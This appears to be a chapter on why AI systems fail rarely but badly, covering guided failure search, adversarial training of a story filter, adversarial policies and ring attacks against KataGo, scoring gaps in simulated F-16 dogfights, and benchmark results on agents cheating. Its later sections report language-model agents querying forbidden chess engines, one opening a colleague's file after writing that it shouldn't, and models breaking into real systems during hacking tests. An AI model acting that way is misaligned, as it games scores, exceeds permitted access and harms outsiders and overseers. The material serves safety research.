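Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, measured how much random testing misses. They trained policies for two simulated tasks, driving a car without hitting a wall and keeping a humanoid robot on its feet. After 300,000 training episodes, the typical humanoid policy fell about once in every 110,000 episodes. A tester would need to run more episodes than that training took to have a 95% chance of seeing one fall.

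They then tried a guided search. The policy fails often early in training, so they used those failures to train a second network to predict which starting conditions are dangerous. The search draws many starting conditions, picks the one with the highest predicted risk and tests the finished policy on it. The table gives the median results for five policies on each task.

| Task | Episodes to find a failure, random testing | Episodes, guided search | Median improvement |
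|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

For the humanoid, guiding the search for failures with a second network cut the expected search time from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train that network. The network also helps to estimate how often failures happen. The tester uses it to sample dangerous conditions more often than they would normally occur, then gives those results less weight to correct for this. To estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% reliability, the guided method needed 15,000 episodes, while random testing needed 510,000.

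So the fourth step holds for random testing but much less for a directed search. However, a directed search relies on the finished policy failing in ways related to its earlier failures. If training removes the old weaknesses and creates an unrelated new one, the second network won't direct the search toward it.

Researchers have since applied similar ideas to language models, which receive billions of requests a day. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for only 1.6% of the requests, but when it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Angell and colleagues found that they could estimate these rare probabilities with 10 to 20 times fewer samples by drawing answers from a deliberately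 unsafe version of the model and correcting for the difference.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast failures that are too rare to appear in a small test. They measure how likely each test request is to draw out a bad answer, take the ten highest values and extend the trend to a larger number of requests. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Such forecasts can help people decide whether to worry, but an error of up to a factor of ten is large when one failure is a catastrophe. The method also assumes that future requests will be of the same kind as the tested ones.

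### Waiting for better models

A more capable system may still make enough mistakes to need safeguards. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 language models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, as agents on general assistant tasks and simulated customer service. Accuracy rose a lot over that period, but reliability, which includes getting the same result on a repeated task, improved only slightly. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt.

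The results for harm were better. The newest models broke the rules of the customer service task much less often, and serious violations were rare. Rabanser and colleagues left harm out of their overall reliability score because an agent could behave well 99% of the time, cause a catastrophe in the other 1%, and still have a good average.

This is progress, but the tests are far too small to show how often rare disasters would happen. The customer service task had 26 usable cases, and each agent attempted them five times. Even if an agent broke no rules in all 130 attempts, the upper bound on its violation rate would be about 2.3% by the rule of three. The evidence is weaker still because the attempts repeat the same 26 cases.

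### Searching for failures and training on them

If a search can find rare failures, developers can train the policy on them. Christiano set out a version of this idea in 2016. He assumed that a judge, perhaps a person, could recognise a catastrophe in any record of the system's behaviour. The judge would be available during training but too slow to consult when the system is in use.

Before each real episode, the developer searches for a situation in which the system would cause a catastrophe. If there is one, it goes into the training data with a reward of −1 and the search starts again. The real episode begins only when the search finds nothing. Checking every possible situation would take far too long, so Christiano suggested a form of adversarial training, in which a second AI, the adversary, is trained to create situations that make the first one fail.

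The approach addresses the variance problem. If the adversary causes a disaster in half of the practice episodes, disasters are no longer rare and a penalty of 1 is enough. With all rewards between −1 and 1, the variance can't exceed 1, so 10,000 episodes give a standard error of at most 0.01, whereas the earlier example needed $10^{12}$ episodes.

Adversarial training fails if a situation arises that the adversary never found. It also needs a judge who can recognise a catastrophe, which is hard if the system's plans are too complicated for a person to follow. Christiano thought the method had serious problems and would not be enough by itself.

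Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, tested the idea on a task with a made-up catastrophe. One language model continued short stories, and a second, the filter, had to reject any continuation in which a character got hurt. Contractors looked for injuries the filter would miss, and the researchers added these to its training data over three rounds. The contractors also had a tool that suggested wording changes.

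| Filter | Time to find a miss, with the tool | Time to find a miss, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 13 minutes | 20 minutes |
| After adversarial training | 26 minutes | 44 minutes |

Adversarial training doubled the time needed to fool the filter to 26 minutes, which is not long for a determined attacker. The remaining misses were milder, such as a story that only implied a death, although the researchers could still find more blatant ones themselves.

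On ordinary stories, every version of the filter missed two or three of 2,447 injuries. This test could not show an improvement that was obvious to the people attacking the filter, which supports the fourth step of the argument. The low miss rate also meant rejecting about a quarter of harmless continuations.

More recent work has refined adversarial training without removing the problem. Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, argue that earlier adversarial training for self-driving cars ignored how few moments are dangerous. They limit how often their adversary can intervene, so it has to learn when an attack would cause a collision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists adversarial training among the methods that reduce failures, but concludes that none can yet ensure the reliability that critical uses need. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*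 (2026) cites a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on recent commercial language models. Go programs have also had adversarial training, after opponents learned to exploit their blunders.

### The weakest step

The fifth step doesn't follow from the other four. They show that ordinary practice and random testing deal poorly with rare disasters. But Gigaflow made dangerous traffic common in simulation, and Uesato and colleagues needed only 33 episodes to find a failure that random testing would take 110,000 to find. If the simulator is accurate and the search is thorough, a policy may learn to avoid the disasters on its own.

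Those conditions are hard to meet outside a game. A Go simulator is perfect because the rules define the game completely, whereas a driving simulator contains only the hazards that someone put in it. It is also difficult to tell when the search is finished. Uesato and colleagues reran the situations in which their policies had failed during training. For one humanoid, this found no failures because the policy had learned to handle those situations, but it still fell in others.

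An external check can have the same problems. Someone has to define a disaster for it or teach it to recognize one, and it can miss cases. Ziegler and colleagues' filter was an external check on the model that wrote the stories, and it needed adversarial training to become reliable.

A better argument for the check is that two imperfect layers are easier to test than one nearly perfect one. Suppose a policy would cause a disaster in one episode in 10,000, and a check misses one in 1,000 of those disasters. Together they would fail once in 10 million episodes. Showing this failure rate directly would take about 30 million episodes without a failure. A developer could instead test the policy on tens of thousands of episodes and the check on a few thousand attempted disasters, which a guided search could supply.

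This arithmetic assumes that the check and the policy fail on different cases. If they share a blind spot and the check misses half of the policy's disasters, the combined rate is one in 20,000, only twice as good as the policy alone.

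## Mistakes that superhuman game players still make

A Go program can beat the best humans almost every time and still make mistakes that an amateur would avoid. AlphaGo made a serious mistake in a widely watched match in 2016, and researchers have since found ways to beat KataGo in most games.

### AlphaGo's lost game

AlphaGo won the first three games of its match against Lee Sedol but lost the fourth, on 13 March 2016. It held a strong position for the first half of that game but resigned after 180 moves, according to the American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol Notches Win Against AlphaGo in DeepMind Challenge Game 4* (2016).

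Commentators admired Lee's move 78, and AlphaGo's reply at move 79 was a mistake. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote that AlphaGo thought it was doing well and only realised its error at move 87. He explained that he meant only the output of the value network, the part of AlphaGo that forecasts the winner. WGBH's *After three losses, master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016) quotes him as saying that this output was around 70% at move 79 and "then dived on move 87".

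AlphaGo's forecast was badly wrong for eight moves, and the program never recovered. A safeguard that stepped in when this forecast fell would have done nothing until move 87.

Garlock (2016) reported in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* that Redmond, a professional player who commentated on the match, became convinced after reviewing the game that Lee Sedol's move 78 didn't work. If he was right, AlphaGo lost because it answered an unusual move badly when a correct answer existed. DeepMind's team was still trying to understand the mistake the next day.

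Hassabis told reporters that the loss would help his team identify weaknesses, according to Fortune's *Korean player beats AlphaGo* (2016). That June, Aja Huang of DeepMind said the team had fixed the problem and that AlphaGo would now answer move 78 correctly. But fixing its play in one position doesn't show how many similar mistakes remain, and a five-game match is far too short to find out.

### An opponent built to find mistakes

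Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues searched for KataGo's weaknesses by training a second program solely to beat it. They expected KataGo to be unusually hard to exploit because it was far stronger than any human and should already have encountered any easy trick in self-play and learned to answer it.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes how they trained this attacker. They used AlphaZero's method with three changes:

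- The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself, and it learned only from positions where it was the attacker's turn. It therefore learned to beat KataGo, not to imitate it.
- When the attacker looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Anyone with a copy of KataGo can do this, because it means running the network on chosen positions and doesn't require access to the weights.
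- The attacker started with random weights, so it would have lost nearly every game against the full-strength program. It began against an early, weak version of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved. Later the researchers also increased KataGo's search.

The first attacker learned to win by making KataGo pass too early. A game of Go ends when the two players pass one after the other. The attacker fenced off one corner and left a few loose stones in the areas that KataGo controlled. Two humans would have agreed that the loose stones were dead and removed them before counting. The computer rules that KataGo trained on have no such step, and under those rules an empty area that touches both colours scores for neither player. When KataGo passed without capturing the loose stones, the attacker passed too and won on the points from its corner.

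This attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, which plays about as well as a top-100 player in Europe. Training the attacker took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues had switched off KataGo's optional settings for following human customs, which some people suspected had made it pass to be polite.

The passing attack worked only when KataGo searched very little. With 8 visits per move, KataGo lost 15% of its games. A slower version of the attacker, which simulated KataGo's search as well as its network, still won 88% of its games.

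### A hand-written rule against passing

To stop the attack, Wang and colleagues added a rule to KataGo's code that lets the program pass only when it has no legal moves outside territory that the opponent could never take. Otherwise, the code sets the probability of passing to zero after the search. This is a simple external check, because it sits outside the learned policy and blocks one kind of action.

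With the rule, KataGo won all 1,000 games against the passing attack, but the rule made it slightly weaker in ordinary play. The version with the rule won 456 of 1,000 games against the version without it when neither searched, and 461 of 1,000 when both used 2,048 visits.

The rule also caused a new mistake. In some positions, called seki, two opposing groups share a few empty points, and whoever plays there first loses their stones. The right choice is to leave the area alone and, if nothing else remains, to pass. In one such position, KataGo without the rule passed and won by 8.5 points. With the rule, it had to play one of the shared points and lost by 25.5.

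Another attacker learned to set up these positions consistently. It beat the version of KataGo that had the rule but lost to the version without it. The rule's designers dealt with the failure they knew about but overlooked a rare case where the blocked move was the right one.

### The ring attack

Wang and colleagues then trained a new attacker against KataGo with the passing rule in place. The attacker found a weakness unrelated to passing. The researchers call the method the cyclic attack because it involves a ring of stones.

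The attacker first builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it with a connected ring of stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo has many chances to save the ring, by making two eyes or by capturing the group inside it, but it plays elsewhere until the attacker captures the whole ring, which decides the game.

KataGo's predicted chance of winning gives no useful warning. It typically stays above 99% for most of the game, then drops sharply, often just one move before the capture.

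| KataGo's search | Passing rule | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | Yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 visits | No | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | No | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | No | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, it takes over an hour per move, even on an expensive home computer. The last two results come from only 50 games each, so the true figure at 10 million visits could be between about 58% and 84%.

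The attacker is bad at Go, and Wang, a novice, beat it convincingly. According to the project's *Human games* page, the test was imperfect because the attacker's search assumed that its opponent would play like KataGo. Still, the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and a novice beats the attacker, as in rock, paper, scissors. An average strength rating such as Elo can't represent this cycle because it ranks every player on a single scale.

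People can also use the attack. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it by studying the attacker's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He won even after giving the program a nine-stone head start. Shin Jin-seo, who played normally and won with a two-stone head start, also had extra thinking time, according to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026).

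The attack also works on other programs. Without any further training, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, even though its search still predicted KataGo's moves instead of theirs. People have since used ring attacks to beat both programs, as well as FineArt and Sai. A second Go program would therefore be a poor check on KataGo's moves.

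### Why rings fool the network

Wu gives a partial explanation in Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. A group needs two real eyes to survive, and as a rough rule, an eye is usually false if the opponent controls two or more of the four points diagonal to it. This rule can fail for groups that loop back on themselves. In a shape called the two-headed dragon, both eyes look false but the group lives.

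People can also fall for this at first, but usually learn the idea once someone explains it. The network has to learn it from examples, and rings are rare. *Go has been un-solved* quotes a comment estimating that such positions appeared in much less than a few tenths of a percent of KataGo's self-play games before anyone added them on purpose. The network therefore applied what it had learned about ordinary groups to rings, where it doesn't hold.

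Self-play didn't correct the mistake, because KataGo's opponent shared it and had no reason to build a ring and attack it.

### Three defences

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions with a ring attack under way. This almost completely stopped the original attacker, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 version of KataGo using 32 visits.

Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo for about 1,155 more GPU-days (one GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day). The attacker recovered, winning 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000 visits. It still used rings, but in a slightly different way.

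Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly:

- **Practice from ring positions.** This was Wu's method, which by then included more kinds of ring and a larger share of the games.
- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** The researchers trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the new KataGo, and did this nine times. In each round 18% of KataGo's training games were against the attacker and the rest were self-play.
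- **A different kind of network.** KataGo used a convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods, so a large ring might be hard for it to recognise. The researchers trained a new program on a transformer, a design in which every part of the board can influence every other part directly.

All three defences stopped the original attacker or nearly did. Practice from ring positions reduced the attacker's wins to zero. After each of the nine training rounds, KataGo won more than 95% of games at 256 visits against the attacker it had just trained against. The transformer program lost 2.5% of its games to the original attacker at 512 visits.

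Then the researchers trained new attackers against each defence.

| Defence | New attack | KataGo's visits | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions (December 2023 version) | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions (December 2023 version) | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions (May 2024 version) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Ring attack from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
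| Nine rounds | Ring attack by a separate attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Ring attack by a separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer network | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones and then must capture one stone back. But Go's superko rule forbids any move that repeats an earlier position of the whole board, and the attacker has arranged the game so that the recapture would repeat one. One of the attacker's dead groups then comes back to life. KataGo's network receives an input that marks the moves superko forbids, but it apparently never learned to use this information here because the rule so rarely matters.

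In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift attack and the retrained ring attack to KataGo's training. The researchers still beat the May 2024 version with a bigger, more elongated ring.

To a human, the rings used in the nine rounds look like minor variations and are about equally easy to defend against, but each one was nearly a new problem for KataGo. The separate attacker had no access to the versions of KataGo from earlier rounds, and it was trained with less than 5% of the computing used for the defended program.

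The transformer program was strong enough to be a fair test of whether convolutional networks cause the weakness. With 32,768 visits per move, it played at about the level of the best humans, and it won two of three games against professionals. Even with twice that much search, it lost 78% of its games to a retrained attacker.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, since all these programs learned that way. An experiment by Ju, Wu and colleagues, in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, suggests self-play can't be the whole explanation. They trained two networks on a million games between strong human players, without self-play. When each test game started with a ring already on the board, the convolutional network lost 70% of 720 games to the original attacker. Rings are probably rare in games between strong human players too.

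Their second network, which mixed convolutional and transformer layers, lost just 24%, but they tested it only against the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues' defences also did well against that attacker, then failed against new ones.

### How things stand in 2026

Wu says in the Go Magic interview that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, because it has seen many more examples. He considers the research problem "still unsolved". Rings differ in size, in the eyes and escape routes of each group, and in how many groups are fighting at once. Examples can't cover every combination, and the network will still misjudge some of them.

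In 2026 KataGo also switched its strongest networks to a transformer design. In *Transformers are here*, AI Sensei, a service that uses KataGo to analyse people's games, reports "fewer misreads in complicated fights". The article doesn't cover how the new networks handle rings. Tseng and colleagues' transformer lost to a retrained attacker, so the change of design alone is little reassurance. Someone would have to train a new attacker against the 2026 networks to find out whether they are still vulnerable.

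The published attacks therefore threaten today's KataGo much less than they did in 2022, but no one yet knows how to make a Go program reliable against new ones.

### Mistakes nobody set out to cause

A deliberate attack shows the worst that can happen. Researchers can measure how often strong programs make mistakes in their own games only when computers can solve the game, because they need to know the right answers.

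Kong and colleagues define perfect play as choosing a best move in every legal position, a much higher standard than beating strong opponents. Their standard Connect Four program chose a best move on 78.5% of turns, but it made at least one mistake in each of its 60 games. On average, it made its first mistake within the first two moves.

The 78.5% rate explains why no game was perfect. Games lasted about 36 moves, so if each move had an independent 78.5% chance of being right, the program would play perfectly in about one game in 6,000 ($0.785^{36}$). To play half of its games perfectly, it would need to be right on about 98% of moves.

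The program did worse in unusual positions. When Kong and colleagues reached positions by playing random moves, it chose a best move in only 33 of 56 (59%). In Chomp, the same test gave best moves in 17 of 34 positions on a 9×10 board and 14 of 35 on a 10×11 board.

On square Chomp boards, however, the same method found a winning move whenever one existed in the sample 9×9 and 10×10 games. The winning strategy on these boards is simple. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the poisoned one, which leaves two equal arms, and then copies each of the opponent's moves on the other arm. Nobody knows such a simple rule for other rectangular boards. Training on wins and losses seems to have found the easy rule for square boards but not the harder one for other rectangles.

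These programs were small and had much less training than KataGo, so their error rates are weak evidence about KataGo's. Many of their mistakes didn't affect the result, because each program was playing itself and didn't exploit them. In the ring attack, by contrast, the opponent was ready to exploit the mistakes.

Larger Go programs also make errors in positions that nobody designed to trick them. In a ladder, one player chases a group of stones in a zigzag across the board, and the result depends on what lies in its path. Beginners learn to work this out. Ju and colleagues tested whether a network's internal calculations contained the answer for 166,500 ladders, half of which ended in escape. Accuracy was 59% for the convolutional network and 80% for the mixed network. These tests didn't use search, which would help. But Shih, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death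 Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* that ELF OpenGo, which does use search, also mishandled ladders.

Even small Go boards are hard to solve. Wu believes that the largest board with a complete proof is 5×5 or possibly 5×6. On the 7×7 board, KataGo found a line in which Black does one point better than people had thought after decades of study, but this is a strong program's evaluation, not a proof.

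Wu had to spend several months training a special version of KataGo for the 9×9 board because the ordinary version's evaluations kept changing. According to *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026), most opening lines rated as draws have stayed stable since the 2024 edition, but the estimated winning chances in some other lines have changed a lot.

An extreme case is a famous problem from an 18th-century Japanese collection, with a very unusual fight across the whole board. Wu says that an ordinary Go program is "basically hopeless" at it. After a week of training in which every game started from that position, KataGo found promising moves that earlier analysts had missed. Enthusiasts later took the analysis further, and Wu thinks that for a while people and KataGo together were a little better than either alone. KataGo could learn to handle the rare position, but only after someone had identified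 it.

### How much the attacks prove

The attacks on KataGo took deliberate effort, and a ring attack is very unlikely to happen by chance. Although people had used KataGo since 2019, Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited these weaknesses before them. So their results don't show how often KataGo blunders in normal games. For a system with no opponent, such as one that controls a furnace, the rate of similar failures might be tiny.

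A long record of success reveals little about whether a game-playing AI has weaknesses. Many people tried for years to beat Go programs and missed a trick that one person later learned from game records. AlphaGo's opponent in 2016 found a weakness without access to its network or a special training program. In fields with opponents, such as air combat and computer security, those opponents have a reason to search for weaknesses and may be able to practise on a similar system.

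The defences also increased the compute needed for attacks, although this depended on how much KataGo searched. The original ring attacker took about 2,223 GPU-days to train, or 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. After the nine rounds of defence, the separate attacker was winning more than 60% of its games at 256 visits after 500 GPU-days, faster than the original attacker had learned to beat an undefended KataGo. But after about 1,400 GPU-days it was winning only 4% at 4,096 visits, whereas the original attacker had won 97% at that setting against the undefended program.

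Defending against any one attack takes little computing. In the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defenders. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a faster way to generate many different attacks might eventually produce a robust program. For now, the defender has to cover every variation, because the attacker needs only one that works.

More search also helps, but it takes a lot of computation. Searching about 2,400 times as much reduced the attacker's win rate against the undefended KataGo from 97% to 72%. More search helped more after the program had also practised on ring positions. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of Tseng and colleagues' work, reports that the attacker's win rate against the December 2023 version fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo searched 16 times as much.

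Search is a limited safeguard because it relies on the same network's suggested moves and forecasts. If the network rates a doomed ring of stones as safe, the search will probably do the same until it looks far enough ahead to find the capture.

An exact solver avoids this problem because it keeps searching until it has proved the answer. The program that Shih and colleagues study works out whether a group of stones can survive. It uses a network to decide which moves to try first, but accepts a group as alive only when the opponent couldn't capture it even with unlimited moves in a row. In one problem the network misjudged the first two moves, but the solver still proved that they won.

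The solver solved 83 of 106 problems from a well-known book within five minutes each. In principle, it could warn KataGo that a group was in danger. But each of these problems concerns a single group in one part of the board, and the solver has to check every reply that might matter. In a ring attack, several large groups fight across much of the board, so a proof would probably take far longer than a player has for a move.

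## When the score leaves out what matters

KataGo's blunders made it lose games, so they were failures by the measure it trained on. A system can also score very well and still do harm, because its score omits something people care about. Better play doesn't fix this and can make it worse, since a stronger player is better at exploiting whatever the score omits.

A cleaning robot rewarded for reducing visible clutter might hide things under tables or in the wrong cupboards. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) use this example in *AI Finds A Way* to introduce 26 real cases in which AI systems surprised their developers. These cases can't show how often such surprises happen. Dharna and colleagues also point out that the training that finds loopholes also finds good ideas. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol broke so many conventions that some players thought the operator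 had made a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win the game.

### A 5–0 win in simulated air combat

In August 2020, DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, held the final of the AlphaDogfight Trials. AI agents from eight teams flew simulated F-16 fighter jets against each other at close range. An agent from Heron Systems, a Maryland company, won the tournament and then fought an experienced F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, who wore a virtual-reality headset.

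The agent won 5–0. In *AlphaDogfight Trials*, DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), who helped to run the contest, attribute this to quick and very accurate gun attacks as the two aircraft first met. Banger survived the early passes only in the fifth fight, by manoeuvring aggressively, but still lost.

The agent would turn head-on towards its opponent, fire and veer away at the last moment. It sometimes came within 100 feet of a collision, according to the Center for Public Integrity, a news organisation.

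Fighter pilots train differently. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Operations Rules and Procedures* (2020) sets a minimum distance of 500 feet between aircraft in most air-to-air training, and 1,000 feet at night. The Center for Public Integrity adds that pilots normally may not attack head-on in training. The distance prevents accidents, but it also matters in combat, because a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the debris and wreck an engine.

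### What the contest counted

The Lockheed Martin team, which came second, published the scoring rules. In Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, an aircraft damages its opponent whenever the opponent is inside a narrow cone in front of its nose. The damage per second is

$$D = \frac{3000 - d}{2500} \quad \text{for } 500 \leq d \leq 3000$$

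where $d$ is the distance between the aircraft in feet. Outside that range the damage is zero. It rises from 0 at 3,000 feet to 0.5 at 1,750 feet and 1 at 500 feet. An aircraft loses when its health reaches zero, and Pope and colleagues list only two causes: gun damage and flying below 1,000 feet. They mention no penalty for a near miss or a collision.

By a rough calculation, an agent that kept to the training rule would have had to give up a head-on attack unless its opponent also turned away. Suppose two F-16s fly straight at each other, closing at 1,200 miles per hour (1,760 feet per second), and one breaks off in a 9g turn, about the tightest an F-16 can make. To pass 500 feet to the side, it must start turning when they are about 3,200 feet apart, before its gun can do any damage. To pass 100 feet to the side, it can wait until they are about 1,450 feet apart, which gives it time to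 fire for almost 0.9 seconds and do about 0.27 points of damage.

Lockheed Martin's agent, which also beat the human pilot 5–0, learned similar tactics. It switched between three policies, and the two that specialised in shooting learned to attack from every side, including head-on. Two teams working separately produced agents that attacked head-on, which suggests that the scoring encouraged this tactic. The third policy had a penalty for getting too close, but it applied when the agent was chasing an opponent from behind and might overshoot.

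The agents dealt much better with the ground, which the contest did count. Early on, they repeatedly crashed into it. Lockheed Martin added its own penalty for flying too low, and the agent it entered in the final lost 57 of 300 test fights, none of them by breaking the altitude limit. (Another of the four finalists did crash three times on the last day.)

The 500-foot rule is a training rule, and an air force at war might accept a close pass for a quick win. But the contest couldn't show whether the risk was worth taking, because agents lost no points for taking it. If each fight carried a 1% chance of a collision, an agent that otherwise won every time would have a 37% chance of surviving 100 fights. The risk might also be higher in a real aircraft, because the simulator told each agent exactly where its opponent was, and real sensors make errors.

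### From the simulator to a real F-16

The next step was the X-62A, also called VISTA, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force uses for research. AI agents from four organisations first flew it in December 2022, against simulated opponents. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems but some differences from the simulations. A safety pilot was on board to take control if something went wrong.

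Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme for DARPA, said that the AI consistently beat human pilots in simulation, but that the simulations had no rules against overloading the aircraft's structure. The team added such rules before the live dogfights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. Some of the earlier wins may therefore have depended on turns that would have damaged a real jet.

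In September 2023, the X-62A flew dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the team started with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to offensive ones, including nose-to-nose engagements. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. That distance is four times the usual training minimum and about 20 times the distance of Heron's closest passes.

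Kohler explains that the Air Force had historically prohibited machine learning in flight-critical systems, partly because nothing independent could control it. In the X-62A, the safety pilots could disengage the AI. They never had to during the dogfights, and Hefron said they hadn't had to in the earlier flights either.

This is encouraging, but who won the dogfights is classified, and the sample is small. Kohler counts 21 test flights in total, while Air & Space Forces Magazine counts 21 before the dogfights began. Even if all 21 flights were independent tests of the same system, a record of no pilot interventions would be compatible with pilots having to step in on about 13% of flights in the long run. The team also changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software between flights, so the later flights tested a different system from the earlier ones.

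The structural limits, the gradual build-up and the wide separation all made an intervention less likely, so the clean record doesn't show that the safety pilots were unnecessary.

### Flights since the first dogfights

On 2 May 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall flew in the AI-piloted jet. Johns Hopkins APL, the laboratory that hosted the AlphaDogfight Trials, says the team had been running tests for the flight since April.

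These tests still differed greatly from real combat. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the X-62A doesn't use real-world sensors or face uncooperative opponents, and that its missions are limited to fighting other aircraft.

Researchers have also tested an automatic safeguard on the X-62A. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime monitor that adjusts the pilot's commands when the aircraft nears a limit on altitude, position or g-force. It kept the aircraft within its limits in all 14 tests, over five flights, even when the pilot tried to exceed them. But it was supervising a human pilot, so the flights don't show how well it would work with an AI agent that had learned to fly at the edge of those limits.

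In July 2026, an AI agent flew a more ordinary F-16 under a programme called VENOM, which fits standard jets with a kit for AI control. The pilot can change between human and AI control with one switch, according to DARPA (2026). DVIDS's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* (2026) confirms that a pilot stays in the cockpit to monitor the AI. James Valpiani, the DARPA programme manager, said that many hard questions remain about how trustworthy AI would be in combat. DARPA plans to use these aircraft to develop agents for fights beyond visual range with several aircraft working together.

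### Winning at chess and Go by cheating

An incomplete score can also reward winning by cheating. KataGo can't cheat, because its program only lets it choose legal moves. A language-model agent that plays through a computer can do much more, such as read files and call other programs.

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such agents take opportunities to cheat. In the board-game tests, the agent had to win at chess or Go from a favourable position against another AI model. The opponent's settings file contained the address of a game engine, a program that could work out strong moves. Finding the address didn't count as cheating, but sending the engine a request did, even if the request failed.

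The table gives the results for eight of the nine agents and their average across the benchmark's ten kinds of task, which include mathematics, writing and software engineering.

| Agent | Cheating in board games | Average over all ten kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2% | 46% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25% | 47% |
| Kimi K3 | 34% | 70% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 50% | 39% |
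| GPT-6 Sol | 82% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93% | 75% |
| Grok 4.7 | 100% | 78% |

An agent's honesty in one kind of task is a poor guide to its honesty in another. Claude Fable 5.1 almost never cheated at board games, but it cheated every time in a test where it prepared documents for a client. Phan and colleagues warn that a low score shows only that an agent didn't take the opportunities to cheat that they had planted.

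The wording of the task strongly affected how often agents cheated. An earlier chess test by another researcher asked agents to beat the best current chess algorithms, which could reasonably be read as permission to use an engine. When Phan and colleagues instead asked agents to show their chess ability against other players, cheating fell sharply. It is therefore hard to say how often agents would cheat in ordinary use, and some apparent cheating may be a misunderstanding of what the user wants.

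But misunderstanding can't explain every case. In a protein-design test, after seven of its own designs had failed, Claude Opus 5 found where a colleague's work was stored. It wrote that using the work would misrepresent its abilities and that it shouldn't look, then opened the file in its next action.

### Hacking exercises that reached real systems

In 2026, AI models broke into real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, from September 2026, covers four incidents involving its Claude models. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic judged that they had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt to hide what they did. Phan and colleagues describe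 a similar incident at OpenAI, in which agents with reduced safeguards breached another company. They name reward gaming, the pursuit of a high score at the expense of the intended result, as a contributing factor. Someone who designs a simulated exercise has little reason to penalise harm to outsiders, because no outsiders are supposed to be involved.

### Would a better score be enough?

If the score leaves out a downside, the obvious solution is to add it. People knew about most of these downsides beforehand, but some would have been much easier to add than others.

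| Missing cost | Did people know about it beforehand? | What adding it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Passing too close to another aircraft | Yes, the Air Force had a written rule | A penalty based on distance, which the simulator already measured |
| Overloading the aircraft's structure | Yes | A limit on the forces in a turn, which the X-62A team added |
| Flying into debris | Yes | A simulator that models debris |
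| Using an engine to win a board game | Yes, but there are many other ways to cheat | A judge who looks at how the agent won |
| Breaking into real systems | Yes, but the designers thought the test was sealed off | A way to tell real systems from simulated ones |

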